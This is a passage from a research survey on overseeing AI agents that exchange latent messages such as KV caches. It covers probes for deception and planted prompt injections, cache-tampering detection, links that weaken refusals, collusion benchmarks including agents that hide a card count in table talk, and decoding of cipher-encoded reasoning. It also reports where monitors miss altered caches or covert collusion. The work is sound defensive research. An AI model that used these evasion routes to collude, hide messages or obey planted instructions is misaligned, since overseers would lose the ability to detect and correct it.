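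The latent message would also have to contain the sign of dishonesty. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes use six layers, while a latent message may contain only a single vector from one layer. Neither of the usual ways of training a link between agents directly rewards it for preserving such signs.

When the message is a full KV cache, an overseer might be able to adapt the follow-up question. They could copy the cache, so the original exchange isn't disturbed, and add "Did you respond truthfully?" A compatible model would then continue from the copy, and the overseer would probe its answer. This seems worth testing, but it would add a model run for every message and wouldn't work directly on a single vector.

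The closest existing test on latent messages is Wang and colleagues' check of whether a KV cache agrees with the sender's public statement. Instead of looking for a general sign of deception, their trained reader estimates the answers to $k$ factual questions from the cache $m$. The check then measures how well those estimates match the answers $\hat{a}_i$ implied by the statement $c$:

$$\Gamma(m,c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(\hat{a}_i \mid m)$$

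If the public statement implies three facts and the reader gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the score is about −0.14. If the last probability is 0.05 instead, the score falls to −1.11, which may be low enough to trigger an alarm. Wang and colleagues set the cut-off using clean messages, and the check caught 93.1% of substituted messages at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%.

That is a promising result for detecting disagreement between text and cache. But the researchers created the mismatches by swapping messages in synthetic exchanges, so no sender chose to lie. The check would also miss a sender whose public statement and cache conveyed the same falsehood.

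A direct test could adapt the private pairings of names and code words that Cheng and colleagues used. Researchers would give some senders a reason to mislead the receiver and others a reason to help. They would label a message deceptive only if the sender had the correct pairing, the sender had a reason to mislead, and the receiver answered wrongly more often than it did with an honest message. Honest messages that failed to convey the pairing would be labelled harmless, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting poor communication. The final test should use motives for deception that were absent from the training data, and the probe's cut-off should be set using ordinary latent messages.

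## Can probes flag off-task, injected or altered content?

Probes can flag many of the instructions that outsiders plant in what an agent reads, provided the training data prevent them from learning shortcuts. They are much worse at detecting altered messages, and a cryptographic check works better for that. Nearly all the evidence on planted instructions comes from single agents reading text, while the evidence on alterations comes from KV caches that agents pass to each other.

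In the earlier example, a coding assistant's subagent returns a KV cache. The cache may concern the wrong task, perhaps because the software attached one from another user's session. It may carry an instruction that a third party planted in a web page the subagent read. Or someone may have altered the cache after the subagent sent it.

An overseer has to check something different for off-task, injected and altered messages. To find an off-task message, the overseer compares it with the job. That is easy when a maths message turns up in a programming job, but caches about two bugs in the same program would look much more alike. An injected instruction may fit the topic perfectly, so the overseer has to check whether it came from the user. For an altered message, the overseer checks whether the cache that arrived is the one the subagent sent.

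### Comparing the agent before and after it reads

In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) introduced a probe for what they call task drift, where text that an agent reads leads it away from the user's request. Even a harmless instruction in the text counts, because the agent should treat the text as data and follow instructions only from the user.

The probe uses two hidden states from the same model. One comes from the last token after the model has processed only the user's request, and the other from the last token after it has processed the request and the outside text. Logistic regression then scores the difference:

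$$\Delta = h(\text{request} + \text{text}) - h(\text{request}), \qquad s = w \cdot \Delta + b$$

This example uses a probe with the earlier weights (2, 1, 0) and no bias. A request for a summary gives the state (4, 1, 0), and adding a clean page changes it to (4.5, 1, 2). A request for a translation gives (1, 1, 0), and adding a page with a planted instruction changes it to (3, 2, 2). The final states score 10 for the clean page and 8 for the planted instruction, although the planted instruction should score higher. Subtracting the state before each page was added removes the part that depends only on the user's request. This leaves (0.5, 0, 2) for the clean page and (2, 1, 2) for the planted instruction, which score 1 and 5.

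Abdelnabi and colleagues trained their probes on harmless questions and tasks inserted into encyclopedia paragraphs, then tested them on malicious instructions of kinds not seen in training. On Mistral 7B, the AUROC was 0.70 at the first layer they tried and 0.999 at layer 23. For all six models, the AUROC was at least 0.99 at the best layer.

A harder test used the same questions in both groups of paragraphs. In the clean group, the question was part of the prose ("you may be wondering..."), while in the other it was an instruction to the model. On a small Phi-3 model, the probe's AUROC was 0.58 at layer 7, close to guessing, and 0.997 at layer 23, so the later layers evidently encode whether a question is an instruction or just part of the text.

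The signal also depends on the developer's instructions to the agent. A second version of the detector uses a small network to measure the distance between the two states. For Mixtral, this distance averaged 0.55 on clean text and 1.57 on text with planted instructions. Ordinary chat logs, which are full of requests, averaged 1.15 when the model had to summarise them. Adding a firm warning to ignore any requests in the logs reduced the average to 0.54. An overseer who changes an agent's prompt would therefore need to check the cut-off again.

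### Shortcuts in the training data

Later studies examined agents that take many steps and call tools. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained linear probes on the agent's hidden state just before each action, which reached AUROCs of 0.93–0.98 on held-out data. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) then achieved similar scores, 0.91–0.98, without looking at the model, using a classifier fitted to seven numbers that describe the position in the conversation and the length of the texts. In the simulated applications that both studies used, injections arrive at predictable moments and usually make a tool's output longer.

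To find out what the probes had learned, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. They also tested the probes on harmless notices formatted like the injection, and on harmless instructions addressed to people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They then trained a new probe with clean twins and look-alike notices among its harmless examples. The table gives the share of cases each probe flagged at a cut-off of 0.5, as the median across six models.

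| Case | Standard probe, familiar applications | New probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | New probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The new probe also uses a different fitting method, which explains part of the improvement, but most of the gain comes from the added training examples. With the old training data, the new method still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications. In new applications, the probe still raises few false alarms but misses 42% of the plain-text attacks.

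A stricter cut-off hides much of the difference. Kale and Vishwanath set the cut-off to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. In familiar applications, the new probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard one. In new applications, the figures were 82% and 80%. These probes learn to detect whether an agent has read an injection, not whether it will obey.

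False alarms cost money because each one triggers a slower second check. At a cut-off of 0.5 in familiar applications, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million tool outputs to that check, and the new one would send 74,000. If each check took one second, the total would be about 88 hours for the standard probe and 21 hours for the new one. Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products, according to Kale and Vishwanath.

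The same idea could work for latent messages. A developer could run the subagent on a page with and without the planted instruction and use the two caches as a matched pair. Without such pairs, a probe on KV caches might learn to flag caches from long pages.

### When another agent does the reading

Baser and colleagues show why an overseer can't assume that the receiver's own defences will work. Their main agent, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to resist planted instructions, followed only 0.4% of them when it read the content itself. When a 3-billion-parameter subagent read the content and passed on its cache through a link, the main agent followed about 30% with the four default links and 44.2% in the worst case. The main agent had learned to resist such instructions in vectors it computed itself, but here the vectors came from another model.

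A probe fitted on the main agent may fail for the same reason, so the subagent is the better place for it. The subagent still reads the page as text, and the overseer can compare its hidden states before and after it does so. An ordinary text filter could also check the page at this point. But internal probes need access to the running model (*DriftNet*, 2026), so the probe won't work if another firm hosts the subagent.

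The overseer could instead apply the before-and-after comparison to the receiver, by running it with and without the cache and subtracting:

$$\Delta_{\text{recv}} = h(\text{cache} + \text{prompt}) - h(\text{prompt})$$

The image-attack experiment described earlier scored a similar difference within a single model. With two agents, every useful message should change the receiver's state, so the probe would have to distinguish planted instructions from legitimate findings. Its training data would need to include many benign caches sent through the same link.

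Baser and colleagues try to correct the cache instead of scoring it, using a guard that applies a small learned adjustment before the receiver uses the cache. In tests where the attacker controlled the sending model, the guard brought the receiver's compliance with harmful requests to within 4.5 percentage points of its normal rate. An attacker willing to retrain the sending model still got past the guard. The tests used harmful requests from users, so they don't show how well the guard handles planted instructions.

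### Alterations that a text checker cannot see

In the June 2026 study by Brito and Baquero, each specialist sends the coordinator a short visible statement along with its KV cache. A verifier reads the statements and can exclude a specialist, but it never examines the caches. The main tests used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 65 questions, with the evidence for each question divided among several specialists. The coordinator relied on this evidence, since leaving out one particular specialist made the answer wrong in 10 of 21 cases that it had answered correctly.

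Brito and Baquero then altered one specialist's cache without changing its statement. The system answered 32% of questions correctly without interference. Two crude alterations each reduced this to zero, and the text checker raised it to only 15% and 14%. The checker also did badly when a specialist made false claims openly. It excluded 33 of 65 dishonest specialists but also 89 of 188 honest ones, which is hardly better than choosing at random.

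A filter based on the size of the keys worked much better against crude changes. It excludes any specialist whose keys from the silent steps are more than 1.25 times as large as the median for the other specialists. The filter caught the altered cache in all 65 questions for both crude alterations and never excluded an honest specialist. Brito and Baquero chose the threshold after the fact, but the filter also caught every crude alteration in a larger test with 7,405 questions.

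The filter caught none of the 65 altered caches in any of three tests where the alterations kept the numbers at their usual size. In one of these tests, the share of correct answers fell from 32% to 8%. The best of the other simple statistics caught 35% of altered caches at a false-positive rate of 5%. A learned filter helped a little at first but failed against an adversary who took it into account. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (2026) also reports that, at one strength of alteration, a detector that used the known direction of the change still missed at least a third of cases for two of the three kinds of alteration tested.

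One alteration that passed the filter was a wrong-task message, an intact cache from a neighbouring question. Such a cache is normal except that it belongs to a different question, so a neutral-only monitor that ignores the current question would probably miss it too. In this test it did little damage. The system answered 34% of questions correctly, the same as when it discarded that specialist's cache.

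### What a signature can prove

An overseer who wants to know whether a message has changed in transit doesn't need to judge its content. Brito and Baquero's software attaches a signed manifest to each cache, listing where the cache came from and what it contained. The manifest uses hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any part of the data changes. With a secret key $k$, the software computes a tag

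$$t = \mathrm{HMAC}_k\big(\text{specialist},\ \text{session},\ \text{model},\ H(\text{statement}),\ \text{metadata},\ H(\text{cache})\big)$$

Before the coordinator uses the cache, the software recomputes the tag from what arrived and rejects the cache if the two tags differ. Someone without the key can't produce a matching tag for altered data. Because the manifest identifies the session, the check also detects a cache that the software has attached to the wrong conversation.

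The check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. The protection comes from the cryptography, and the test mainly confirms that the software applies it correctly, so these results are not comparable to a probe's recall. The earlier runs had not saved complete caches, so the replay had to rely on stored descriptions of them. In separate tests on real cache data, the software rejected a change to a single number.

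A valid tag proves only that the key holder signed the cache. If the subagent read a page with a planted instruction, its cache includes that instruction and the tag is still valid. If an attacker controls the subagent, the subagent can sign a harmful cache. Brito and Baquero explicitly exclude compromised specialists from the protection. A signature therefore can't replace a probe for planted instructions, but it can assure the overseer that the receiver gets the same cache the probe scored.

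Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, put the proof inside the cache by adding a faint pattern, which depends on a secret key, to its numbers. Their software recognised the pattern in all 1,500 handoffs with no false positives, and it rejected 99.8% of caches replayed from another query. The pattern survives as later agents add to the cache, so the operator can check an early agent's contribution three handoffs later. They argue that this covers compromised agents, because an agent can't produce a valid pattern without the key. But each agent holds its own key, and they concede in their threat model that the method only partly covers an agent that marks its own corrupted output.

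Links complicate both methods because they are designed to change the numbers. A tag on the sender's cache won't match the link's output, so the platform has to check the cache before conversion and sign the result again afterwards. That second signature would still be valid if the link itself had wrongly altered the content.

### A link that makes the receiver refuse less

Huzaifa and colleagues found that agents complied more with harmful requests when they exchanged latent messages instead of text, even without an attacker. They trained the links between agents only on harmless mathematics data and left the agents unchanged. They measured compliance on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over four benchmarks. In a system with a Llama sender and a Qwen receiver, the score rose from 4.4 with text messages to 31.1 with latent ones. It rose from 3.2 to 31.7 in a chain of three agents, and from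 12.5 to 20.8 when two experts fed a summariser.

The change shows at the very start of the receiver's answer:

| Condition in the two-agent system | Chance that the first token begins a refusal |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 0.82 |
| Text message | 0.84 |
| Latent message, untrained link | 0.94 |
| Latent message, trained link | 0.29 |

The receiver can still refuse. When Huzaifa and colleagues forced its answer to begin with "Sorry", the compliance score fell from 31.1 to 1.6. They suggest that training rewarded the link for getting questions answered but not for preserving refusals. The training method also matters, since a link trained on harmless mathematics by trial and reward scored only 7.9.

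Huzaifa and colleagues didn't test whether a probe on the message could detect this, but there are reasons to doubt it. A probe on the sender can't detect the change because the sender's hidden states are the same whatever the link does to them. If a neutral-only monitor were fitted on the trained link's output, the link's effect would be part of its baseline, since every message passes through the link. The monitor might flag messages about harmful requests as unusual, but it could also do so with a safe link.

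A supervised probe on the link's output has a better chance. The developer would label each message by whether the receiver then refused, and fit a direction that predicts refusal. But the receiver also gets the request itself, so the message only partly determines whether it refuses.

It is simpler to measure the receiver directly. The model already computes a probability for every possible first token, so the overseer can add up those in a set $R$ of tokens that begin refusals:

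$$p_{\text{refuse}} = \sum_{v \in R} p(v \mid q, z)$$

Here $q$ is the request and $z$ is the latent message. Comparing this sum with and without $z$ on a fixed set of harmful requests would have revealed the fall from 0.82 to 0.29 before anyone deployed the link, without training a probe. The test would miss a link that weakens refusals only on kinds of request outside the set, so the set should be broad. The overseer should also repeat the test after every retraining.

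A developer who finds the problem can often fix it by retraining the link. Huzaifa and colleagues retrained nine deliberately corrupted links, rewarding refusals of harmful requests and correct answers to harmless ones. The average compliance score fell from 70.3 to 4.8, which was lower than with the original links trained on harmless data. Compared with those original links, accuracy was about the same on competition mathematics but lower on hard science questions (33.6% versus 36.4%).

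## Do probes read an agent's decision or only its instructions?

Probes for collusion mostly detect whether an agent was told to collude, and respond much less to whether it decided to do so. Probes for planted instructions often have the same flaw. Probes trained on better examples pick up some information about the decision, but not enough for a reliable alarm at a low false-positive rate. All the experiments in this section probed agents that communicate in text, but they are relevant to latent messages because the labels for those usually come from the sender's instructions too.

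### NARCBench: scoring a whole group

Rose and colleagues published the NARCBench benchmark in April 2026 and later extended it to four open-weight models. In the main tests, four agents work on a task together, and two of them first agree on a secret plan in a private channel. The probe takes each agent's hidden state at the last token of its public message, from a band of five middle layers. A logistic regression trained to separate colluders from honest agents then scores each agent.

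The benchmark has three tiers:

- Core: committees vote on 50 decisions in 17 fields, such as medicine and finance, and the colluders push for the worse option. The researchers tested the probe on each field after training it on the other 16.
- Transfer: the agents do six other kinds of task, including reviewing code, trading shares and framing the news. The probe gets no training beyond Core.
- Stego: the agents play blackjack. One colluder keeps track of the cards and hides the count in ordinary table talk, using a code that it agreed with its partner beforehand. The partner decodes it and adjusts its bets. Again, the probe has seen only Core.

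To judge the group, the overseer has to turn four agents' hidden states into one number. Suppose the agents score 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and −0.4. Rose and colleagues compared five methods:

- Peak Suspicion takes the highest score, 2.1.
- Deception Split subtracts the average of the bottom two scores from the average of the top two, which gives 1.9 − (−0.1) = 2.0. It assumes that exactly two agents collude.
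- The Asymmetry Probe fits a classifier to the scores' variance, range, mean and Deception Split.
- Sorted Concatenation joins the agents' full vectors in order of their scores, compresses the result to 50 numbers and fits a classifier to those.
- Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how closely the agents' vectors point in the same direction, averaged over all six pairs.

If one honest agent happened to score 2.1 and the other three scored 0, Peak Suspicion would still be 2.1, but Deception Split would be only 1.05. However, Deception Split can miss a group in which three of the four agents collude.

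On the Core tier, four of the methods had an AUROC of 1.00 with every model, and Activation Alignment ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. The table gives the AUROC on the other two tiers, with Transfer first and Stego second.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.56 / 0.74 |
| Deception Split | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.40 |
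| Asymmetry Probe | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 0.65 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.99 |

No method was best in every setting. GPT-OSS's Transfer figures cover only three of the six tasks, because its attempts at the others ended in refusals or failed the researchers' checks. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With eight Qwen agents instead of four, the best method's AUROC on Transfer was between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on how many colluded.

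The Stego results are the most striking because the table talk looks innocent. A Claude Sonnet model that read the talk caught only 11 of the 20 collusive games, even after seeing examples of collusion from the probe's training data. But the probe may have detected the colluders' instructions rather than the hidden signal. The honest agents didn't have those instructions, and each agent's system prompt was in its context when the researchers took the vectors.

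At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best method with Llama on Transfer caught only 38% of collusive runs.

### Adding agents that refuse

NARCBench can't show whether its probes detect the instruction to collude or the decision to do it. Every colluder received the instruction and carried out the plan, since Rose and colleagues discarded runs in which the plan failed. No honest agent received the instruction.

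Mohsin and Rahman added the missing cases in November 2026. Their committees have three to eight Qwen3-14B agents, which discuss a decision for four rounds and then vote. At some point, selected agents receive a private brief telling them to steer the vote towards the worse option without anyone noticing. Several other groups resemble the colluders:

- Decliners get the same brief and the same invitation to a private channel, plus a note saying that they have decided not to take part. They then refuse in the private channel.
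- Free choosers get the brief and the invitation, and a sentence saying that the decision is theirs.
- Honest coordinators get a private channel and a legitimate reason to use it.

Mohsin and Rahman report that the benchmark has 2,500 committee episodes and 1,476 code-review episodes, although the counts they list by committee type add up to 4,300. They scored each discussion before the vote. After the vote, a rule that flags any group with a vote for the colluders' option detected successful collusion with an AUROC of 0.990, without using the model's hidden states.

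A probe trained with NARCBench's method separated colluders from decliners with an AUROC of 0.46, no better than guessing. A stronger probe, whose harmless training examples included decliners and other look-alikes, separated them with an AUROC of 1.00 and caught 86% of collusion attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

However, the stronger probe could have achieved this by detecting that the brief was present and the note was missing. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman ran the same public messages through the model again, without the brief or the private messages. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell to 0.75 in the code-review task, 0.77 with Qwen3-32B and 0.80 with a Mistral model.

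Without the brief, the model is only rereading a public message, so its hidden state can reflect the agent's decision only as far as the wording reveals it. Even a probe that detected the decision would therefore lose accuracy in this test. The drop shows that the probe needed the private context, but the probe may still have been detecting the decision.

Comparisons between agents with the same prompt are more informative. In some groups with the ordinary collusion brief, the agents neither made a private deal nor voted for the target option. The probe still flagged 59% of these groups, compared with 90% of groups that acted on the brief and 5% of groups with decliners. Among agents free to choose whether to join, the probe ranked those who joined above those who refused with an AUROC of 0.86. On average, refusers scored 2.17 standard deviations above an ordinary message and joiners scored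 4.92. The decision affects the score, but the brief alone also raises it a lot.

This matters if many agents receive an instruction to collude and few act on it. Suppose 100 groups receive the instruction and ten act on it. At the rates above, the probe would flag nine of those ten and about 53 of the other 90, so only about one in seven flagged groups would have acted. An overseer might still want all 62 alarms, since somebody told those agents to collude. But the alarms wouldn't justify punishing or disconnecting every flagged agent.

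Detecting the instruction is most useful when the overseer can't see it. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote, so the transcript contained little evidence of collusion. A classifier that used every agent's public position in every round caught 5% of all attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%. The probe does much better than this classifier mainly because it has access to the private brief, so the comparison doesn't show that the probe would do better with the same evidence.

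### Can a probe detect the decision?

Mohsin and Rahman also trained a probe only on agents that were free to choose whether to collude, using those that joined in as the bad examples and those that refused as the harmless ones. Both groups had the same brief, so the probe couldn't tell them apart by detecting it. This decision probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on new scenarios. It separated agents that colluded from those that declined with an AUROC of 0.93, or 0.73 without the brief and private messages, compared with 0.61 for the earlier probe.

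The hidden states therefore contain more than the instruction, but Mohsin and Rahman conclude that the decision probe mainly responds to agreeing in private, which is not exactly the same as covert intent. Its worst false alarms were for agents that were coordinating honestly. The agent's private replies were in its context, which may explain part of the 0.98. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best version caught only 45% of attempts, and adding more examples of joiners helped little.

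Another experiment removed the instruction to collude. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on replies from colluders that had acted on their instructions, leaving those instructions out of the training text, and a second copy on replies from honest coordinators. In the test, every agent had the same honest prompt, and only the copy of the model differed. In a pilot, the colluding copy voted for the target option 96% of the time, and the honest copy never did.

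The probe that had relied heavily on the brief separated these two copies with an AUROC of 0.995, and the decision probe did so with an AUROC of 0.928. On messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the target option, the AUROCs were still 0.991 and 0.891. A probe trained on instructed agents can therefore work when there is no instruction to detect.

This is good evidence against the view that such probes respond only to the text of a prompt, but the test covered only ten scenarios, and the probe may have detected some trace of the colluders' writing style that fine-tuning left in the model. The cut-off also did not transfer. The first probe flagged every run with the colluding copy, but also 21% of runs with the honest copy and 28% of runs with the unmodified model. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding runs.

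Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the first probe detects an active collusive goal that the agent hasn't refused, whether the goal came from a prompt or from training. This would explain why agents that held the brief but never acted on it still scored high. It also fits the results of an intervention. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from colluders' hidden states while the colluders were writing, the success rate of collusion fell from 41% to 26%, compared with 43% when they removed a random direction. The model therefore seems to use the probe's direction when colluding. But adding that direction to decliners' hidden states didn't make them collude, so something else seems to determine whether the model takes part.

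Neither study shows that probes reliably detect collusion that agents arrive at on their own. Rose and colleagues tested a simulation in which two agents review each other's work but can't send enough of it for a proper check. At least one agent was labeled as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds. Sorted Concatenation had an AUROC of 0.73, Activation Alignment 0.64, and the other three methods about 0.5. The researchers could not determine whether the agents had colluded deliberately or just judged badly. On similar published episodes, Mohsin and Rahman's probe had an AUROC of 0.50, while a simple word-count classifier had 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly.

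### Seeing a planted instruction and obeying it

Planted instructions raise the same problem, since an agent can read one without obeying it. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, distinguishes exposure, where the planted instruction is in the agent's context, from commitment, where the agent goes on to make the harmful tool call.

The experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the emails, files and other data that agents handle in simulated applications. In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B did 240 tasks with a planted instruction and 40 without one. It chose a harmful tool in 141 of the 240 attacked tasks. Sinha probed the agent's hidden states at two points before it chose a tool.

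The usual training method compares the 141 unsafe cases with all 139 others. A probe trained this way gave an early alarm for all 141 unsafe cases, but also for all 99 attacked cases in which the agent stayed safe. Its AUROC was 1.000 for exposure and only 0.672 for commitment.

For example, suppose exposure raises one number in the hidden state by 10, and commitment raises another by 1. The average unsafe case is (10, 1). Of the 139 other cases, 99 are at (10, 0) and 40 are at (0, 0), so their average is about (7.1, 0). The difference of means gives the weights (2.9, 1). A clean case scores 0, an exposed but safe case scores 29, and an unsafe case scores 30. A random change of one unit in the first number moves the score by 2.9, which is enough to hide the 1 point that commitment adds. If all the harmless examples are exposed, the weights become (0, 1), and exposure no longer affects the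 score.

Sinha retrained the probes on exposed cases only and repeated the test with two other models. The table gives AUROCs. The text classifier in the last column uses word frequencies from the same context.

| Model | Usual training: exposure | Usual training: commitment | Exposed cases only: commitment | Text classifier: commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 | 0.855 |
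| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 | 0.945 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 | 0.921 |

The usual training method produced three quite different probes. The Mistral probe even tended to score clean cases above exposed ones. The mix of training cases doesn't explain this, because clean cases made up a similar share of the harmless examples for Mistral (about 11%) and OLMo (13%). An overseer therefore can't assume that probes trained the same way on different models measure the same thing.

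Part of the improvement from retraining comes from changing the fitting method. The usual probes compare a case with the average of each group, while the retrained ones in the table use logistic regression. With the original fitting method, retraining on exposed cases raised Qwen's commitment score only to 0.763, and OLMo's barely changed, from 0.785 to 0.792. Logistic regression also transferred badly to four new styles of attack, where its AUROC with Qwen was 0.572, compared with 0.756 for the simpler probe and 0.794 for the text classifier.

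The text classifier's results show that an overseer who can read everything the agent reads doesn't need a probe to predict commitment, but with latent messages that text may not exist. Sinha also tried translating the vectors with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes a vector in words and the other rebuilds the vector from the description. A classifier trained on these descriptions had an AUROC of only 0.570 for commitment, or 0.704 with three descriptions per vector. Asking Qwen to forecast its own behaviour gave 0.615.

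Even the retrained probe would raise many false alarms. At 90% recall, it flagged 34% of the cases in which the agent read a planted instruction but didn't obey it. If 1,000 agents read a planted instruction and 100 were about to obey, the probe would flag 90 of those 100 and about 309 of the other 900.

### A protocol for latent messages

The controls from these studies can be adapted to latent messages, although nobody appears to have run the full set on such messages. The last column below is a proposal.

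| Control | What it guards against | Version for latent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the outcome, and include failed attempts | The probe detects the vote or action | Score the message in transit, or the receiver before it acts |
| Include agents that hold the instruction and refuse | The probe detects the instruction | Collect messages from senders that refuse |
| Compare different choices under one prompt | The probe detects the prompt | Give all senders the same brief and let them choose |
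| Remove the instruction and score again | The probe depends on private context | Rebuild the message without the brief, as far as possible |
| Train the goal into the weights | The probe works only on instructed agents | Use a fine-tuned sender with an ordinary prompt |
| Fit a classifier without using the hidden states | Length or position gives the answer away | Use message size, timing and number of silent steps |
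| Separate exposure from commitment | The probe detects what an agent has read | Compare receivers that obey a planted instruction with receivers that ignore it |

Of the two collusion benchmarks, Mohsin and Rahman's is the better test of a strict cut-off. A false-positive rate of 1% allows 19 false alarms in their 1,900 harmless discussions, but none in the 36 or fewer harmless runs in NARCBench's Transfer tier. Mohsin and Rahman also found that unfamiliar wording in the briefs raised the false-positive rate above its target.

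### Does the instruction travel with the message?

The answer depends on the kind of message. A LatentMAS cache includes the entries for the sender's prompt, so it would contain any instructions to collude. A probe could then score perfectly by detecting those instructions, and such a probe would also flag a sender that refused to follow them. Deleting the prompt's entries before scoring would help, but the later entries would still carry traces of the instructions, since the model attended to the prompt while computing them.

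A single vector might contain all of the sender's brief, a trace of it or none of it. Researchers could test this by training a linear probe to distinguish messages sent under a collusion brief from messages sent under honest briefs of similar length. An AUROC near 0.5 on new messages would suggest that the messages don't carry the instruction in a form that a linear probe can detect. Researchers would have to repeat the test on the output of any link between the agents.

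Removing the instruction is harder with latent messages than with text. Mohsin and Rahman could place the same public sentence after a clean prompt, because a sentence contains only its words. With LatentMAS, researchers could record the vectors that the sender feeds back into itself during its silent steps, then replay them after a clean prompt. But the model produced those vectors while it had the instruction, so they may still encode it. If the probe's score stayed high, the probe could be detecting either the instruction or the decision.

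That makes the shared-prompt comparison the most useful control for latent messages. All senders would get the same brief, and each would choose whether to join the cartel. The choice is hard to label because a sender that communicates only in vectors doesn't state its decision. Researchers could label it from the sender's later public action, together with a matched control that measures whether the sender's message moved the receiver towards the cartel's aim. Requiring both would exclude senders that tried to collude but failed to influence the receiver, so those cases need a separate label.

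The blocked condition in the auction experiment already provides part of this design. But none of the senders in that experiment refuse, and they didn't choose the collusive code, so they made no decision for a probe to detect.

A main agent that takes in a subagent's cache may receive a planted instruction the subagent read, but it may not obey it. To detect obedience, researchers would train a probe on the main agent's hidden states before it acts, using only cases in which the cache contained a planted instruction, so that the probe learns to distinguish agents that obey from those that don't. A separate probe on the cache could detect the instruction itself. The overseer could quarantine any cache in which that probe detects an instruction, and use the obedience probe's score to decide which agents to stop immediately.

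## What does translation into text offer, and at what cost?

Translation can show an overseer things that nobody thought to train a probe for. But the text often contains invented details, and translating a vector into 100 words takes about 200 million times as much computation as scoring it with a linear probe. Most of the evidence comes from translating the hidden states of single models that read or write text. Existing translators would need changes before they could read a KV cache or a vector that has passed through a link.

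### Listing the nearest words

The simplest translator, known as the logit lens, needs no training. The overseer takes a hidden state from an earlier layer $\ell$ and applies the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, which the model normally uses only after its last layer:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(h_\ell W_{\text{out}})$$

Suppose a hidden state is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has three words, with weights (2, 1) for "low", (1, 0) for "bid" and (0, −1) for "cat". The words score 5, 2 and −1, so "low" gets a probability of 95% and "bid" about 5%. The overseer gets a ranked list of words for each vector rather than a sentence.

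Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, used this method to recover reasoning that a person couldn't read. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Albany" becomes "Nyonal". The model still answered in English. They tested it on 50 multi-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, and it answered 72% correctly. The right person appeared in its encoded reasoning in 73.5% of cases, and the right state in 83.7%.

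At each step, the decoding procedure took the most likely word from the hidden state at layer 58, without using the cipher, and dropped repeats and low-scoring words. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then turned the list into a readable paragraph, and a larger Llama model graded how closely the paragraph matched the true reasoning. Decoding from layer 58 worked much better than decoding from layer 40, and dropping low-scoring words helped further. For a question about the US president in 1905, most of the argument was in the word list, which included "Roosevelt", "born New York City" and "Albany".

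The paragraphs also contained errors. In one case, the true reasoning named Hillary Clinton as Secretary of State in 2009, but the word list also contained the fragment "Cond" several times. The paragraph first said that Condoleezza Rice held the office, then that Clinton did. The model may have considered Rice, who was in office until January 2009, but the paragraph presented a possible alternative as a conclusion. Another paragraph gave Sally Ride's year of birth, which appeared in neither the true reasoning nor the word list.

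This was a fairly easy case because the model had learned to reason in English before light fine-tuning taught it the cipher. Fang and Marks warn that a code that develops on its own may not correspond to English as closely. They also used the true text to find that layer 58 worked best, and an overseer of latent messages wouldn't have that text.

Among latent messages, the averaged embeddings that CIPHER sends should be the easiest to read this way, because each one is a mixture of vocabulary embeddings. The overseer would compare each message with the embedding table instead of using $W_{\text{out}}$. This comparison isn't possible for the 128-number vectors in Gazzaev and colleagues' channel, because word embeddings have a different number of entries.

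### Asking questions about a vector

An activation oracle is a language model that developers have trained to answer questions in words about another model's hidden states. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe how the vectors get in. The software records the hidden states $h_1,\dots,h_{10}$ for the last ten tokens of a prompt, all from one layer. The oracle's own prompt contains ten placeholder tokens and a question. Early in the oracle's computation, the software changes the hidden state $r_k$ at each placeholder to

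$$\tilde r_k = r_k + s\,\|r_k\|\,\frac{h_k}{\|h_k\|}$$

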